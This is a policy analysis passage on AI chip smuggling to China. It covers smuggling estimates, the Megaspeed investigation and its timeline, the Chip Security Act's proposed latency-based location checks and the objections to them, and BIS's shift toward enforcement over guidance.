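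By mid-November 2026 the government had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to the Department of Justice (2026).

### How many chips have reached China unlawfully?

The best-known estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The estimate ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. It combines press reports and other public evidence with assumptions about how much smuggling goes unreported, and the range is very wide because the result depends so heavily on those assumptions. The median is seven times the 20,000 or so H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had received under licence by August 2026.

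In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after the United States tightened controls on the H20. At an assumed $60,000 per chip, that would be about 17,000 chips. The estimate includes only the sales the newspaper could trace.

Later court cases make the bottom of Grunewald and Fist's range look too low. At $40,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, the $510 million of servers in the Supermicro indictment would contain nearly 13,000 chips. If prosecutors are right, one network moved that many in a few weeks in 2025. This does not directly test an estimate for 2024, but it suggests that smugglers can move tens of thousands of chips a year. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the reward bill, has cited reports of at least eight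 Chinese networks with deals of more than $100 million each.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, but Hao Global had already been shipping chips for months.

Larger figures in the press often combine smuggling with sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries and with rentals abroad, which were generally lawful before November 2026. These totals may be useful for judging China's computing power, but they overstate smuggling.

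### The Megaspeed affair

US authorities suspect that Megaspeed diverted some of its Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers to investigate internally, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). The Justice Department is running a criminal investigation but had brought no charges against the company by late November 2026.

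| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its sales records |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; BIS agents and Singapore officials visit the company and interview its chief executive |
| After the visit | The Justice Department takes the lead |
| 29 October 2026 | The New York Times publishes allegations about a former Megaspeed executive |
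| 16 November 2026 | BIS announces its rule on remote access |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List |

The Commerce and Justice departments confirmed the events of 2024 and 2025 in their joint statement, but did not say that any chips had reached China or which rules Megaspeed might have broken. Singapore and Malaysia are investigating whether servers or chips routed through Malaysia were sent on in breach of declarations or local rules, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

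*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, far more than Bloomberg's figure of $4.6 billion. The two figures may measure different things, and neither is an estimate of smuggling. Megaspeed rented much of its hardware to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. One of the other six listed companies is an Alibaba unit in Singapore. Alibaba called that listing "erroneous" and said the unit had never diverted restricted chips.

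The affair became a political crisis because Jensen Huang acknowledged a relationship with the former Megaspeed executive, whom some US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the accusation groundless. Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not reached a conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later. The important questions for export policy are whether Nvidia checked its customer properly and whether Commerce acted quickly enough.

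Seventeen months passed between the visit to Megaspeed and its listing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed listed for months. He added, "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). The listing committee can add a company by majority vote, so State, Defense and the Treasury may have had enough votes to list Megaspeed, but Commerce chairs the committee and publishes its decisions. It is not publicly known whether the committee voted.

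The government may have delayed listing Megaspeed because a listing can warn a suspect, or because Nvidia had already stopped selling to the company. It also avoided new listings for a year to protect its trade truce with Beijing. But Nvidia's decision did not bind other suppliers, and investigators had already alerted Megaspeed by visiting it.

The New York Times reported that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. Trump has backed Lutnick. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have forced a decision on listing Megaspeed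 within 30 days.

BIS announced the remote access rule four days after Huang resigned. Officials were already working on it in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*, so the scandal did not produce the idea, though it probably explains why the long-delayed rule came out that week. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal, but it would not have stopped the smuggling that investigators suspect, which was already illegal.

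### Checking where chips are

Congress may soon require a more direct check. The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act 42–0 in March 2026. Like the AI Overwatch Act, it is due to be part of the annual defence bill, which has not yet passed.

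The committee's version of the bill gave Commerce a year to introduce a "chip security mechanism" of its choice. The options included regular inspections, statements by the company that holds the chips, and signals from the chips themselves. Manufacturers would have to report credible information about diversion. The bill did not require location tracking or a remote off switch, and Commerce could waive some rules if they threatened US competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*.

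The signal method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so:

Maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China. Slow networks make a chip look farther away than it is, but it can look closer only if someone extracts its key. A chip that never responds may have been smuggled or just be switched off or disconnected. BIS would have to follow up on chips that don't respond, but it would know where to send its inspectors.

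Location checks cannot show who is using a chip. If a data centre in Malaysia rents its servers to a Chinese company, every chip is still in the right place. The checks would therefore help against smuggling but not against unlicensed rentals.

Inspections could be more effective if companies could not predict them. Rehman (2026), writing as a non-specialist, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require random ones. A company that knows when an inspector is coming can prepare. The Supermicro allegations support this objection and also suggest that inspectors should test whether the machines work.

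The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

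Nvidia's later actions weaken the argument that tracking is infeasible. On 30 November it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. This should help with customers who cooperate, but it is less certain to work against a buyer who removes the software or disconnects the machines. The harder problem of preventing tampering therefore remains.

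Security is a better objection. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that hidden access or off switches in chips would help hackers. In *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), cryptographers similarly warned that criminals can exploit access to encrypted data built for the government. This argument is strong against a remote off switch, because an attacker who gained control of it could shut down hospitals' or banks' computers. It is weaker against a location check, which needs only a signed reply and no access to the customer's data.

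A central record of every advanced chip's location would also raise privacy concerns, since thieves and foreign governments would want it. Commerce could reduce the risk by letting manufacturers keep the detailed records and report only chips that seem to be in the wrong country. Foreign customers may still distrust chips that send their location to an American company. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the H20 in July 2025 partly because US lawmakers had called for tracking.

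### More enforcement, less advice

Exporters complain that BIS has become quicker to penalise them and slower to give guidance. Writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, Powers says in *Mind the Gap* (2026) that BIS is stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that public engagement and licensing speed both fell, partly because of staff turnover and a long government shutdown. Mondaq's article on the 2027 budget cites reports that BIS told licensing officers not to discuss cases informally with applicants.

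BIS staff answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in the 2025 financial year, 15 per cent more than the year before, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report*. This is limited evidence against the complaint, because the increase may mean that exporters were more confused, and a count of answers does not show whether they were useful. The 2027 request also includes 38 engineers, who would help with licence decisions and testify in criminal cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*.

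The lack of advice is a particular problem for AI chips because BIS has left so many terms unclear, including "bona fide" data centres and computing power provided "for" a restricted company. Without guidance, a data centre operator with a Chinese customer may turn down lawful business or break the rules by accident. Clearer answers would also leave investigators with fewer honest mistakes to separate from deliberate evasion.
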